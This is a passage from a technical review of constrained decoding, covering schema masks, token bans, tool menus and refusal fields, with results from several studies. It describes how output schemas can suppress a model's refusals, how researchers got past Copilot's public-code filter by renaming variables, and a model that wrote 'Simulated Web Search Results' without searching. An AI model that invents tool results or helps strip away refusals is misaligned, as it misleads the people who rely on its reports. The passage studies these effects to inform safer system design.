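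The evidence on validity rules also conflicts. When *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* required GSM8K answers to be integers instead of any string, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 45.9%. The paper reports that the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 63.0%, but its main results list that model's starting accuracy as 73.2%, not 81.6%. When Nguyen and colleagues combined a whole-number rule for GSM8K answers with a format rule, accuracy rose.

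### Words that the mask puts in

A schema mask can leave the model only one possible continuation, such as the name of the next field. That name then becomes part of the prefix and can influence the reasoning that follows. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* tested this by renaming the reasoning field from "steps" to an instruction to solve the problem step by step and show all the work. The new name appeared only in the schema that the mask enforced.

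This single change shifted GSM8K accuracy by −12.1 to +7.8 points across seven models. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 81.3% to 89.1%, while Llama-3.2-3B fell from 60.5% to 48.5%. When the prompt also used the new name, Llama-3.2-3B rose to 68.5%.

On Math500, the same change lowered the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from 41.8% to 24.0%. The model scored 47.4% when the prompt also included the new name. For these two models, the harm seems to come from forcing them to use a name that the prompt had not mentioned. But Qwen2.5-3B did worse when the new name was in both the prompt and the mask than when it was only in the mask, so matching the prompt to the mask does not reliably fix the problem.

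### Valid output with the wrong content

A program can easily check whether a reply is valid JSON, but not whether its contents are right. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, studied this problem in models small enough to run on a personal device. The main test gave simple arithmetic, logic and text problems to three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. It compared a prompt that asked for JSON with a mask that allowed only a JSON object containing an answer.

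| Measure | JSON by prompt | JSON by mask |
|---|---|---|
| Valid output | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct answer | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct answer in usable form | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid output with a wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The mask turned many visible failures into wrong answers that software would accept. The share of usable correct answers hardly changed on average, because gains and losses offset each other. The two Qwen models lost 6.1 and 12.6 points, while SmolLM2-1.7B gained because it had often failed to produce valid JSON without the mask. Ray also found a loss of 15.3 points on Qwen2.5-3B.

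In a calendar test, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn a meeting request into a tool call with the date, time, length, attendee and topic. With a prompt alone, all 200 calls were valid and 91.5% were correct. With a mask, all 200 were still valid, but only 48.0% were correct. Of the 104 wrong calls with the mask, 102 were wrong only in the meeting's length. In one, the user asked for 30 minutes and the model booked 180.

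Masking in the strict sense cannot explain this drop. If nearly every unmasked call already obeyed the rule, the mask had almost nothing to remove, and the output should have stayed about the same. Nguyen and colleagues' argument implies that accuracy could not have fallen much below 91.5%, so something else must have changed. The mask may have been stricter than the validity check, for instance by fixing the order of the fields or the spacing. The cause could also be the prompt or the software that ran the model.

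Ray treats the loss as a property of the whole system, including the software. In the main test, SmolLM2's accuracy with a mask depended on which of two programs ran the model, while Qwen's results were similar on both. A developer can catch such problems by running the same requests with and without the mask and comparing the content of the replies, since checking only whether the replies were valid would have missed the calendar errors.

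Ray also recommends solving the problem before applying the schema. In a smaller study of four models, accuracy was 26.8% with an answer-only schema, 36.5% with a schema that left room for a short explanation, and 40.7% when the models reasoned freely before putting their answers into the schema. That study had only 20 examples per type of task, so the exact differences are uncertain.

### Spare capacity

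Fan proposes that formatting competes with reasoning for a limited capacity. A model with spare capacity can solve a problem while keeping track of brackets, quotation marks and field names, but a model near its limit makes more mistakes.

To test this, Fan gave models 100 hard mathematics problems with three kinds of prompt. The first asked only for step-by-step reasoning, the second for a detailed analysis in prose, and the third for the same analysis in a complicated JSON structure. Comparing the two detailed prompts separates the effect of the format from that of longer instructions.

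| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Sonnet and Haiku were about equally accurate with the short prompt, but Haiku typically used seven times as many tokens on problems that both solved. Fan takes this as a sign that Haiku had less spare capacity.

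Most of Haiku's loss came from a limit on reply length. Replies could be no longer than 2,048 tokens, and 49% of its JSON replies reached that limit. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, Haiku's accuracy rose to 84.0%, and the gap shrank from 36.2 points to 4.7. GPT-4o mini never reached the original limit and gained only two points from the higher one, so its loss is better evidence that formatting competes with reasoning. Its accuracy also fell as the structure grew more complicated, from 58.3% with one reasoning field to 47.1% with a list of steps and 36.3% with the full structure.

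A structure that leaves no room for reasoning causes a different problem. GPT-4o scored 58.7% with a single reasoning field and 17.0% when the JSON held only an answer. This may also explain some of the loss in Ray's main test, where the mask allowed only an answer.

Stronger models may also lose some accuracy on harder problems. On 133 AIME problems, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% with the short prompt and 91.0% with detailed JSON. It solved ten problems only with the short prompt and three only in JSON, a difference that could be due to chance. The finding that Sonnet is unaffected is also uncertain. When Fan later repeated the test with the most complicated structure, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the company's service, because the other conditions stayed stable.

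These experiments did not use grammar-based token masks, so they support an explanation of why format instructions make reasoning worse, but they don't show whether a mask uses up the same capacity. A mask could even reduce the burden on the model, since the program keeps the brackets valid.

### Blocking the words of the reasoning

Format masks mostly affect the text around the reasoning. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2026) instead tests a mask on the words of the reasoning itself. The prompt stays the same, so the model isn't told about the mask. At each step, if the model's most likely token would begin a new word, the program masks that token and the model writes its next choice. The program leaves the rest of the word alone, so the model can finish it normally. Harsher versions mask the top two or more choices.

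The main measure is retention, the share of the problems a model normally solves that it still solves under the mask. On GSM8K, with only the first choice blocked, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B kept 8% of its correct answers. The instruction-tuned version, which was further trained to follow requests, kept 48%. Some failures were arithmetic errors, and in others the model repeated itself in a loop.

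The instruction-tuned models kept more correct answers even though the mask moved them further from their first choices. Kamijo and colleagues measure this distance by comparing the original probabilities of the blocked token and its replacement. In the soup example, "pot" was 2.7 times as likely as "saucepan", so the distance is 1.4 bits.

The tests covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. Larger models were generally more robust, and the advantage of instruction tuning grew with size. Llama 3 was an exception, since instruction tuning gave no advantage at about 8 billion parameters, though it did by 70 billion. The advantage appeared in multi-step reasoning but not in factual recall or multiple-choice questions. Multiple-choice questions are a weak test of reasoning here because the mask often blocks the letter of the chosen answer.

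Masking reduces accuracy much more in the middle of words than at the start. When Kamijo and colleagues blocked the top two choices in the middle of words, accuracy on 100 GSM8K questions fell to between 1% and 5% in all four model families. Gemma 3 12B scored 1% in this test, but 81% with a stronger intervention at the start of words. A model can often switch to a synonym if it hasn't started a word yet, but partway through a word it may have no other sensible continuation. This is another reason to prefer the selective ban that Candussio and colleagues tried over a list that blocks fragments of words.

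Code has few synonyms. A Python function often needs "def", "return" or "for" in a particular place, where no other word works. On HumanEval, a test of short Python functions, no model kept any of its correct answers, except one that kept one of 102 in one condition. A guardrail that happens to block a programming keyword could therefore break code completely while having little effect on prose.

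The detours also made answers longer. On GSM8K, blocking the first choice increased the average length by about 40%, which raises the cost and makes replies more likely to hit a length limit.

This test is much harsher than a typical ban list, which acts only when the model is about to use a listed word. Suppose a solution has 100 words, Taboo intervenes at every one, and each intervention is equally and independently likely to ruin the answer. At 48% retention, each intervention has a 0.7% chance of ruining the answer. A ban that intervened twice would then preserve about 98.5% of the correct answers, or about 95% for the base model, which has 8% retention.

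Real interventions differ in how much harm they do because some words matter much more than others. A ban on "Wait" would interfere far less often than Taboo, but possibly when the model was about to correct a mistake. Its effect would depend on whether the model found another way to begin the correction.

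## When the mask weakens the option to decline

A mask can remove the option to decline when it restricts which answers a model can give, not just their format. If a JSON schema has a text field, the model can still write "none of these" or "I can't help with that" in it. If the field accepts only the names of three tools, the model has to name one of them, even when it would almost always have declined without the mask.

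Developers limit a model to a fixed list of options when it sorts text into categories or chooses tools for an AI agent. Google Cloud's *Structured output* suggests a list of labels such as "positive" and "negative", so that the software receiving them doesn't also get "good" and "bad". If those two labels are the only options, a review that is neither positive nor negative still gets one of them.

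### How a menu hides a refusal

Suppose a shop's assistant has tools for refunds, calendar entries and weather forecasts. A user asks whether a landlord can keep a deposit, and none of the tools fits. Without a mask, the model declines 90% of the time, usually in a full sentence and sometimes with the single word "None". For simplicity, each reply counts as one token.

| Reply | No mask | Menu of three tools | Same menu plus "None" |
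|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't have a tool for that" | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Refund | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Calendar | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Weather | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

With the three-tool menu, the model calls the refund tool 60% of the time, ten times as often as it would without a mask. Someone reading only the tool calls might conclude that the model classified this as a refund request. The better samplers described earlier would not help, because *q* and *g* are the same when there is only one step.

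Adding "None" to the allowed answers helps, but the model then declines only 50% of the time, compared with 90% without the mask. "None" means the same thing as the sentence the model would otherwise use to decline, but the mask spreads that sentence's probability across all the allowed answers instead of giving it all to "None".

If the program always takes the most likely token, it would answer "None" every time in this example. But if the model had given the sentence a probability of 0.85 and "None" only 0.05, the program would call the refund tool every time, although the model would still decline 90% of the time without a mask.

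### A test with "None" always on the menu

Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested whether small models still decline when declining is one of the allowed options. *The Format Tax* had found that format instructions lower accuracy and that masking lowers it only a little further, but it warned against applying that result to tool calls.

For the test, Lee took 200 user requests from MetaTool, a public benchmark for choosing tools. Each request appears in two versions. One version lists ten tools, including a suitable one. The other lists ten different tools, none suitable, so the correct answer is "None". The prompt tells the model to answer "None" when no tool applies.

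Each model answered the same prompt under three conditions:

1. Free answer: no mask, with up to 256 tokens.
2. One line: no mask, but the program stops the answer at the end of the first line.
3. Menu: still one line, with a mask that allows only the ten tool names and "None".

The second condition is there because a menu both restricts the words the model can use and ends the answer as soon as the model has written one item. Comparing free answers directly with the menu would mix the two effects.

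Lee tested open-weight Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, in English and Korean. In the Korean tests, the user's request was in Korean, but the instructions and tool names stayed in English. The program always chose the most likely token, and five runs of each combination gave 36,000 answers. The table shows how often the models correctly declined when no tool fitted. The last column shows how the menu changed accuracy on requests that needed a tool, also compared with free answers.

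| Model | Language | Free answer | One line | Menu | Change in declining, free to menu | Change in choosing the right tool, free to menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | English | 65.0% | 59.0% | 35.5% | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| 0.6B | Korean | 64.0% | 44.0% | 63.5% | −0.5 | +20.0 |
| 1.7B | English | 77.0% | 74.5% | 50.5% | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| 1.7B | Korean | 73.0% | 61.5% | 48.5% | −24.5 | +10.1 |
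| 4B | English | 57.0% | 57.0% | 48.2% | −8.8 | +59.6 |
| 4B | Korean | 58.2% | 57.7% | 59.7% | +1.5 | +62.7 |

The models correctly declined 8.8 to 29.5 percentage points less often in four of the six cases. The changes in the other two cases were small enough to be due to chance.

For the smallest model in Korean, stopping the answer after one line lowered correct declining by 20.0 points, and then adding the menu raised it by 19.5. Without the one-line condition, the comparison would have shown a change of only 0.5 points and suggested that neither step had any effect. In English, the same two steps lowered correct declining by 6.0 and 23.5 points.

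### What the menu repaired

Switching from one-line answers to the menu turned 698 wrong answers into correct uses of "None". In 545 of these (78%), the one-line answer had contained neither "None" nor the name of a tool. For the smallest model in Korean, this was true of 325 out of 330. Lee also found that in none of the 698 had the model already made the right decision and lost credit only because of the order in which it mentioned "None" and a tool.

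Lee concludes that restricting the model to a menu of allowed answers repairs unreadable output without improving the model's judgment. This fits most of the cases the menu corrected, but in the other 153 the model had given a readable wrong answer and the menu changed it to the right one. The published percentages imply that the menu also turned about 1,180 correct refusals to call a tool into wrong answers, for a net loss of about 480 correct answers out of 6,000.

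A wider comparison of 16 models makes the explanation less certain. The menu helped most where one-line answers had been least accurate, and it made no clear difference whether those mistakes were unreadable or readable but wrong. The menu may therefore help weak models just because they have more mistakes to correct.

When a request needed a tool, the menu raised accuracy in all six cases. With the menu, the two smaller models named a tool more often, whether or not one fitted. On requests with no suitable tool, the share of their answers that named one rose by 17 to 24 percentage points from the free condition to the menu condition.

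The 4-billion-parameter model's large gains have a different cause. Its free answers often named several tools, which Lee scored as wrong. In English, cutting its answers off after one line raised its accuracy from 12.9% to 66.6%, and the menu added only 5.9 points more.

Whether a menu is worthwhile therefore depends on how many requests fit no tool. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model in English, the menu raises accuracy by 11.2 points on requests that need a tool and lowers it by 26.5 points on those that don't. It lowers overall accuracy once more than about 30% of requests fit no tool. If an unwanted tool call does more harm than a missed one, the menu stops being worthwhile below that percentage.

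### The threshold near 0.48

Lee also measured the masked mass at the first token of each answer. It did not predict how much the menu would reduce correct declining until it passed about 0.48, after which the reduction grew steeply. The uncertainty interval for this threshold runs from 0.32 to 0.52, and Lee calls the analysis exploratory because it was added after the main results were known.

The results for individual models do not support a single cutoff. Lee examined requests that a model had correctly declined in both languages before the menu was added. For the 4-billion-parameter model in English, the menu changed 2% of these answers to wrong ones when the masked mass was between 0.10 and 0.13, 38% when it was between 0.20 and 0.26, and 71% above that. Serious losses therefore began well below 0.48. For the smallest model, masked mass did not reliably predict losses.

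Masked mass also did not explain the difference between the languages. Before collecting the data, Lee predicted that the menu would do more damage in Korean because the models would put more probability outside the menu. The typical masked mass was higher in Korean for all three models. But among requests declined correctly in both languages, the menu caused more losses in English for the smallest and largest models, with no clear difference for the middle one.

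Masked mass depends on a model's wording as well as its decision. When Lee put the same prompts into the chat format that these models normally use, the models tended to repeat the label "tool:" before writing "None". No menu item begins with that label, so the mask would remove it. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model in English, the median masked mass rose from 0.33 to 1.00. A mask can therefore remove nearly all the probability at the first token even when the model is about to give an answer that is on the menu.

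The main experiment used plain text prompts. In the chat format, the models produced far fewer unreadable answers, so there would be less for a menu to repair. The experiment also covered only one benchmark, one family of small models and one program for running them. Every prompt with no suitable tool included two worked examples answered "None", which probably raised the rate of declining in all three conditions. The differences between conditions are therefore more informative than the absolute percentages, but those differences may not apply to today's much larger models.

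### Mixed results from an earlier test

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, had already compared free answers with a menu on the same benchmark. Their menu, part of a JSON schema, also included "None". The last two columns cover requests tied to particular kinds of user, such as students or software engineers, where a suitable tool was available.

| Model | No tool fits, no mask | No tool fits, menu | A tool fits, no mask | A tool fits, menu |
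|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83.6% | 60.9% | 55.3% | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.3% | 78.4% | 74.4% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.6% | 72.3% | 58.6% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 66.2% | 73.9% | 81.7% |

The menu helped every model choose a suitable tool, but its effect on declining ranged from a loss of 22.7 points to a gain of 28.7. The paper suggests that the menu pushes a model towards naming a tool even when none is suitable. This could explain the result for Qwen2.5-3B but not the gains for the two Llama models. Those gains might come from repairing unreadable answers, but there was no one-line condition to test this.

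The tools' names also affected how often a model picked "None". The paper's main method replaces each tool's name with one that the model tends to produce from the tool's description. With the menu in place, the new names raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on requests with no suitable tool from 60.9% to 74.5%, but lowered Llama 3.2 3B's from 72.3% to 65.5%.

### When a schema makes tool calls impossible

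In these tests, "None" was always available. A schema can also remove an option, as in the clash between JSON schemas and tool-call tags mentioned earlier. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* traced that clash after a business agent stopped using its tools. The paper tested six open-weight models with 20 to 397 billion parameters and one closed model, GPT-5.4 mini, on tasks that required outside information, such as checking whether a company was legitimate.

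When tools were enabled without a JSON schema, every model called a tool in every session. When the schema was also enabled, the open-weight models never called a tool, while GPT-5.4 mini still called one in every session. The results were the same for schemas with one to three fields and those with more than 20.

The mask caused this by blocking the opening symbol of the tool call. Qwen models begin a call with a tag that starts with an angle bracket, but a JSON object has to start with a brace. The paper checked the mask at the start of the output, before a field name and before a value, and found the bracket forbidden at all three. JSON allows an angle bracket inside quoted text, but by then the model is already writing its final reply. The paper traced this mechanism only for the Qwen format. Other models mark their calls differently, but the mask would block any marker that cannot begin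 a JSON object.

Instructions and further training made no difference. The models made no tool calls even when the developer set the software to require one, or after training on 6,000 additional examples. Training can change the probability a model gives to a tool call, but the mask then sets it to zero.

The models still had to fill in the schema, and the results could be misleading. One reply filled a field with "Simulated Web Search Results" although the model had not searched for anything. Another set "need_search" to true, but no search followed. Someone who saw only that the agent made no calls might think it had decided it didn't need the tools.

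The remedy was to run the model twice, first with tools and no schema, then with the schema and no tools to write the final answer. The model again used tools in 100% of sessions, and every answer still fit the schema. The drawback is the extra run, which also needs a longer prompt.

### Refusals under a schema

Masking can also prevent a safety refusal. Suppose a developer's schema has a single field, where the model must identify the religion of a person in a photograph by choosing from four options. A model that would normally refuse to guess has to name one of the four. A free-text field would let it write a refusal, but a program might store the refusal as if it were an answer. Because output constraints can also be misused to suppress refusals, providers need to give models a way to refuse that does not depend on the developer's schema.

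When OpenAI introduced schema masks in 2024, it put refusals in a separate field named "refusal" because, it explains, a refusal may not fit the developer's schema. In its newer Responses API, a refusal is a separate type of content. OpenAI promises output that matches the schema only if the model does not refuse and the reply is not cut short.

Anthropic distinguishes Claude's own refusals from those triggered by classifiers, which check a reply while Claude is writing it (*Handle streaming refusals*). If a classifier intervenes, the reply ends with the stop reason "refusal", and the response includes a category, such as "cyber", and a short explanation. When Claude itself refuses, the refusal arrives as ordinary text, so a program that checks only the stop reason could miss it. A strict schema also has no room for ordinary text outside its fields, unless the provider lets a refusal override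 the schema.

A refusal from a classifier also counts as a successful response, so a developer who monitors only the error rate will miss it. Anthropic recommends tracking refusals separately. Google Cloud similarly reports why generation stopped, and the safety ratings, in fields separate from the model's content.

These arrangements depend on the provider's software. Developers who run an open-weight model with an ordinary grammar engine have to add their own way for the model to decline.

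### Leaving room for "none of these"

A separate refusal field covers unsafe requests, but not requests that have no good answer. OpenAI warns that a model may make up content when the input is unrelated to the schema, because it will always try to follow the schema. The company suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values or a fixed sentence then. Its schemas require every field to be present, but a developer can allow a field to contain "null", which means no value.

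A null value does not show why the field is empty. The photograph might not have contained the information, or the model might have declined to give it. A separate status field, with options such as "answered", "no suitable answer" and "declined", would distinguish these cases.

The position of the status field probably matters. OpenAI's models write fields in the order the schema lists them. If the status comes first, the model decides whether to answer before it writes anything else. If it comes last, the model has already filled in the other fields, which makes "answered" a more natural continuation.

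Lee's results show that adding an option to decline is not always enough. "None" was on every menu, and the models still used it less often than in their free answers. Running the model twice could help too. The model would first decide in its own words whether any item fits, and would see the menu only if one does. The evidence for two runs is that they restore suppressed tool calls, so developers would still have to test whether they also preserve the option to decline. The test needs to include requests for which no item is right, because a menu can improve accuracy on every other request while making the model worse at declining.

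## Whether a ban removes a tendency or moves it

A menu of tools can stop a model from declining by leaving it no other way to do so, but a word ban usually leaves many. In an old thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *[Reproducible] gpt-3.5-turbo logit_bias -100 not functioning*, a programmer wanted to stop GPT-3.5 Turbo from apologizing and banned the token for "sorry" with a space in front. The model still refused to give out a phone number, but its refusal now began "I'm afraid I cannot". In another thread, *Gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 outputs non-English words when logit_bias is set*, a programmer asked GPT-4o mini to say "Hello World" and banned both tokens of that phrase. The model wrote "hello, world!", which uses four other tokens.

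A ban can move a tendency instead of removing it, because the mask removes tokens only after the model has computed its internal state. If "pot" is banned, the model's computation after "Boil it in a" is the same as it would be without the ban. Whatever made "pot" likely is still present and may also favor "saucepan", a misspelling or a longer description. The mask changes which token the program writes, and therefore the text the model reads next.

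A ban can remove the content, lead the model to paraphrase it, or relocate the tendency behind it to some other feature of the output. Suppose an operator bans a brand's name because the model favors that brand. If the ban removed the favoritism, the model would give balanced advice. If the model paraphrased, it would praise "the one with the red logo". If the tendency relocated, the model might review the brand's rivals more harshly. Counting banned words cannot distinguish these outcomes, because the count is zero in all of them.

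### The same content in other words

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a mask to stop models from copying their training data. It blocks any token that would complete a run of ten tokens found at least ten times in that data. They prompted models from the GPT-Neo family of up to 6 billion parameters with the first 50 tokens of training passages, then compared the next 50 tokens the models generated with the original text.

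The mask made the continuations much less similar to the original overall, but some were still near-copies. The models misspelled a word, changed the punctuation or wrote "&" for "and", then carried on with the memorized passage. The mask changed only about one token in ten. In 0.16% of cases, the masked text was noticeably closer to the original than the unmasked text.

A sampler that follows *g*, the model's own distribution restricted to permitted texts, would still allow every paraphrase that the rule fails to list. Filters that check finished text have the same weakness. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had an option to block suggestions that matched public code. Ippolito and colleagues got past it by translating the variable names in their prompt into French, after which Copilot reproduced a well-known function with French names.

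In their Taboo experiments, Candussio and colleagues also measured how much meaning survives a ban. Besides the fixed list and the selective ban that backtracks, they tested listing the forbidden words in the prompt and steering the model's internal activity. For steering, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits this activity into thousands of features. They found the feature most active for each forbidden word and pushed the model's activity away from it.

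Two models then tried to guess the target word from each description. The table shows results for descriptions by Gemma 3 4B. A guess counts as successful if the target's first token was among the guesser's ten most likely tokens.

| Method | Descriptions that obeyed the rules | Gemma's successful guesses | gpt-oss-20b's successful guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% | 24.7% | 9.3% |
| Prompt | 91.2% | 11.3% | 3.6% |
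| Fixed mask | 98.5% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Backtracking | 96.4% | 17.0% | 8.8% |
| Internal steering | 55.7% | 21.1% | 5.7% |

Both masks enforced the ban better than the prompt did, and the guessers still identified the target more often. The descriptions lost some information compared with those written without a ban, but kept most of it. The guessers were weak, with Gemma succeeding only 30% of the time even on descriptions written by people, so the comparison between methods matters more than the percentages.

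The methods ranked similarly with human guessers, who identified the target from 38.1% of descriptions written under a mask, 31.0% of those written with steering and 23.4% of those written from the prompt. The samples were small, with 80 cards divided among all the systems. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a mask pushes the model towards less obvious but more precise wording, while a model given a list of forbidden words becomes vague.

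Sometimes the ban did destroy the content. Under a mask, Gemma described semolina as a small drop of liquid, often salty, like a tear. There is usually some way to write around a blocked word, as Kamijo and colleagues found with a much harsher mask, but the model does not always find a good one.

Neither the prompt nor the masks barred the models from using the target word itself. With reasoning on, gpt-oss-20b gave it away in 4.1% of descriptions without a ban, 7.7% with the fixed mask and 12.4% with backtracking. Blocking related words seems to have made the target word a more likely choice. Some of the successful guesses may come from these leaks.

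### Banning phrases instead of tokens

Sometimes the operator wants to remove the wording itself. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) studied the stock phrases of AI-written fiction. The name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often in stories by Gemma 3 12B as in human writing. A ban that makes the model call its heroine Nadia instead removes what the operator objected to, even though the new name plays the same part in the story.

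Paech and colleagues compared two ways to enforce long lists of such words and phrases. A token ban blocks the first token of each entry, which also blocks every other word that starts with that token. Their own sampler backtracks like the selective Taboo ban, but only after a whole phrase appears, and it lowers the probability of the phrase's first token instead of always blocking it. It can also catch sentence patterns such as "It's not X, it's Y".

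With lists of 2,000 to 8,000 entries, the sampler eliminated every listed pattern, and GPT-5 scored the writing slightly above the unmasked baseline of 67.8 out of 100. Under the token ban, the score fell to 28 with 8,000 entries, and the text became repetitive, misspelled and incoherent. The sampler is slow, however, because each time it returns to an earlier token, it discards the tokens generated since. Throughput fell by 69% with 1,000 entries and by 96% with 8,000.

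The sampler can also apply a soft ban, which lets a phrase through when nothing else fits. Suppose a user asks for an essay about tapestry weaving, and the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and gives its next choice, "Mural", 0.0005. A mild ban divides the probability of "Tapestry" by 100, to 0.0099. "Mural" is still only about a twentieth as likely, so the sampler rejects it as implausible and allows "Tapestry". At a somewhat stronger setting, the soft ban removed about 90% of listed phrases from ordinary stories but allowed them when the prompt asked for them.

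Paech and colleagues also used the sampler's corrections to train the model itself to give the phrases lower probability. Without any mask, the trained versions of Gemma used 83% to 92% fewer of the listed patterns, and their writing scores stayed close to the baseline.

This is good evidence that a ban can remove particular phrases without damaging the text. But the suppression score counts only listed patterns, so it would not count a new cliché that replaced an old one. In the trained versions of Gemma, vocabulary variety stayed between 95% and 101% of its original level, which suggests that they did not overuse a few substitutes.

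### A preference that shows in numbers

A tendency that has moved is easier to detect when it has nothing to do with the task. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues prompted one model, the teacher, with the statement that it was obsessed with cats. They had the teacher continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", then trained another copy of the model, the student, on these lists. The student sometimes named cats as its favorite animal, although the lists never mentioned them.

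An obvious defense is to find the numbers that the teacher overuses and ban them. Kim and Choi (2026) tested the effect of such a ban in *A balloon effect*. They used two open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, and 16 traits. Eight traits were a love of a particular rare animal, such as ravens or snails, and eight were emotions, such as anger. The teacher's system prompt described the trait, while the control's prompt described the control only as a helpful assistant. The teacher and the control both extended lists in six formats without words: three-digit numbers, punctuation, mathematical operators, hexadecimal codes, DNA-like strings and short lines of code. There were 192 combinations of model, trait and format.

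Part of the signal in the number lists reflects the animal's traits. A Qwen teacher that loved lions wrote numbers of 700 and above 6.6 percentage points more often than the control, while one that loved mice wrote them less often than the control. Across 28 animals, body weight and top speed together explained 37% of the variation in this difference. When Kim and Choi held the model's internal directions for size and speed at neutral values, the spread between animals fell by about half.

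### Closing one outlet after another

Kim and Choi blocked the ways a banned tendency could reappear using two methods. The first, the preference chain, keeps the format intact. The researchers find the character that the trait teacher overuses most at a particular position, ban it there, and repeat the search on newly generated lists. For example, a teacher whose trait was a love of slugs wrote 8 as the second digit slightly too often. When they banned that, the teacher overused 3 as the third digit, and when they banned the 3, it overused 8 there instead. After a third ban, no new excess appeared.

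An excess counted only if it appeared in both halves of the data and exceeded a threshold based on how much neutral prompts differ from one another. Of the 192 combinations, 131 had such an excess before any ban. Banning it produced a new excess in 102 of these and none in the other 29. The same procedure found no excess in 24 runs that compared neutral prompts. A new excess appeared more often in Qwen (70 of 96 combinations) than in Llama (32 of 96).

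Between 77% and 95% of the reproducible shift was common to all the traits, so not all of the 102 cases show a specific preference being expressed in a different way. Telling the model to love something, hate it or just think about it made the lists follow the prompt's pattern less closely. The first few links in a chain mostly reflect this shared effect, and neutral prompts that name no target would not reproduce it.

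Kim and Choi therefore ran a stricter test, applying each of six sets of bans to all eight of Qwen's animal teachers, for 48 cases in all. The traits still left distinct patterns in the output. In 45 cases, a teacher's pattern in one half of the data matched its own pattern in the other half better than it matched any other teacher's, compared with six expected by chance.

Evidence that bans cause a particular trait to appear in new places is less consistent. With numbers, an excess specific to one animal appeared in 17 of 32 cases under a common ban, compared with two of eight without one. With hexadecimal codes, it appeared in only one of 16 cases under a ban.

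The second procedure, the name chain, bans every digit, so the model can no longer write the list it was asked for. Under this ban, a teacher model with a preference for snails wrote "Snail, Snail, Snail", and the name made up 1.9% of list items. With the name banned, it wrote fragments such as "snai", which made up 2.6%. With the first three letters banned, it wrote items that began with "sn", such as "snill, snoo, snip", which made up 2.4%.

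Across all the rare animals, fragments typically replaced most of the lost names, and 67% to 91% of that excess remained as two-letter beginnings after the next ban. Words with a related meaning accounted for at most 2%. The bans moved the tendency instead of producing paraphrases, because a reader can't learn anything about snails from "snoo". However, the digit ban is a stress test because it makes the task impossible, and a real guardrail would usually reject such output.

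### Why rescaling explains only part of the shift

Some of the movement comes from rescaling the remaining probabilities after a ban. Suppose the control and the trait teacher both write 3 in a certain position 10% of the time, but the control writes 8 there 10% of the time and the trait teacher 20%. After a ban on 8, the control writes 3 with probability 0.10 / 0.90, or 11.1%, and the trait teacher with probability 0.10 / 0.80, or 12.5%. The two models wrote 3 equally often before the ban, but they now differ by 1.4 points, which is more than the 0.5-point threshold for Qwen's number lists.

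Kim and Choi calculated that this kind of rescaling could produce 56% of the new excess on numbers, but only 12–13% on hexadecimal codes and DNA-like strings. The rest arises because, once the mask has changed one character, the model continues from a different list and its later choices change too.

The internal state behind these choices remained nearly constant. Kim and Choi measured the difference that a trait makes to the model's internal activity, which they call the trait vector. In Qwen, the vector's similarity to its original direction typically stayed at 0.977 or above along a chain, compared with 0.989 when they repeated the measurement without a ban. At every stage, the vector still matched its own trait better than the others in its group. This is expected because the ban did not change the system prompt, which still described the trait.

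The trait vector also helps identify the trait behind an unfamiliar pattern of symbols. When Kim and Choi used it to choose among eight traits, it ranked the right one first in 43 to 72 of 96 cases for Qwen, depending on how they split the symbols into tokens. Chance would give 12. It was much less useful for predicting where the trait would appear next. Of the characters still allowed, the one the trait favored most became the next outlet in only 18–31% of links.

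These results don't require a model that is trying to hide something, and none of the studies discussed here shows a model deliberately concealing an intention. The teachers were prompted to love snails or to feel angry, not to keep it secret, and one angry teacher quoted its instructions in its answer. When Kim and Choi held the text fixed and neutralized the positions where a trait showed, the signal elsewhere stayed about the same size, so the model was not compensating for the loss. The near-copies and Taboo descriptions also need no hidden motive, because the prompts called for continuing a familiar passage or describing a word.

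### A trait that one ban closed off

Kim and Choi got different results when they installed the trait by fine-tuning (further training). They trained teachers on 200 short exchanges about a favorite animal, mixed with 400 ordinary answers, and gave them no system prompt. In 144 combinations of model, trait and format, no teacher overused any character enough to start a preference chain. The threshold for overuse was higher than for prompted teachers, but even at lower thresholds, these teachers looked no different from others trained without a trait.

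When Kim and Choi banned a format's whole vocabulary, however, the trait's name appeared in 136 of 192 combinations, compared with 104 for prompted teachers. When they banned the name too, the excess moved to words that began with the same token. The teacher trained to like chub, a freshwater fish, wrote "chum", and the one trained to like quolls wrote "quinoa" and "quell". After they also banned that first token, the words no longer pointed to the trait. The teacher trained to like warblers wrote words such as "moon", "pattern" and "error", with no measurable trace of the bird.

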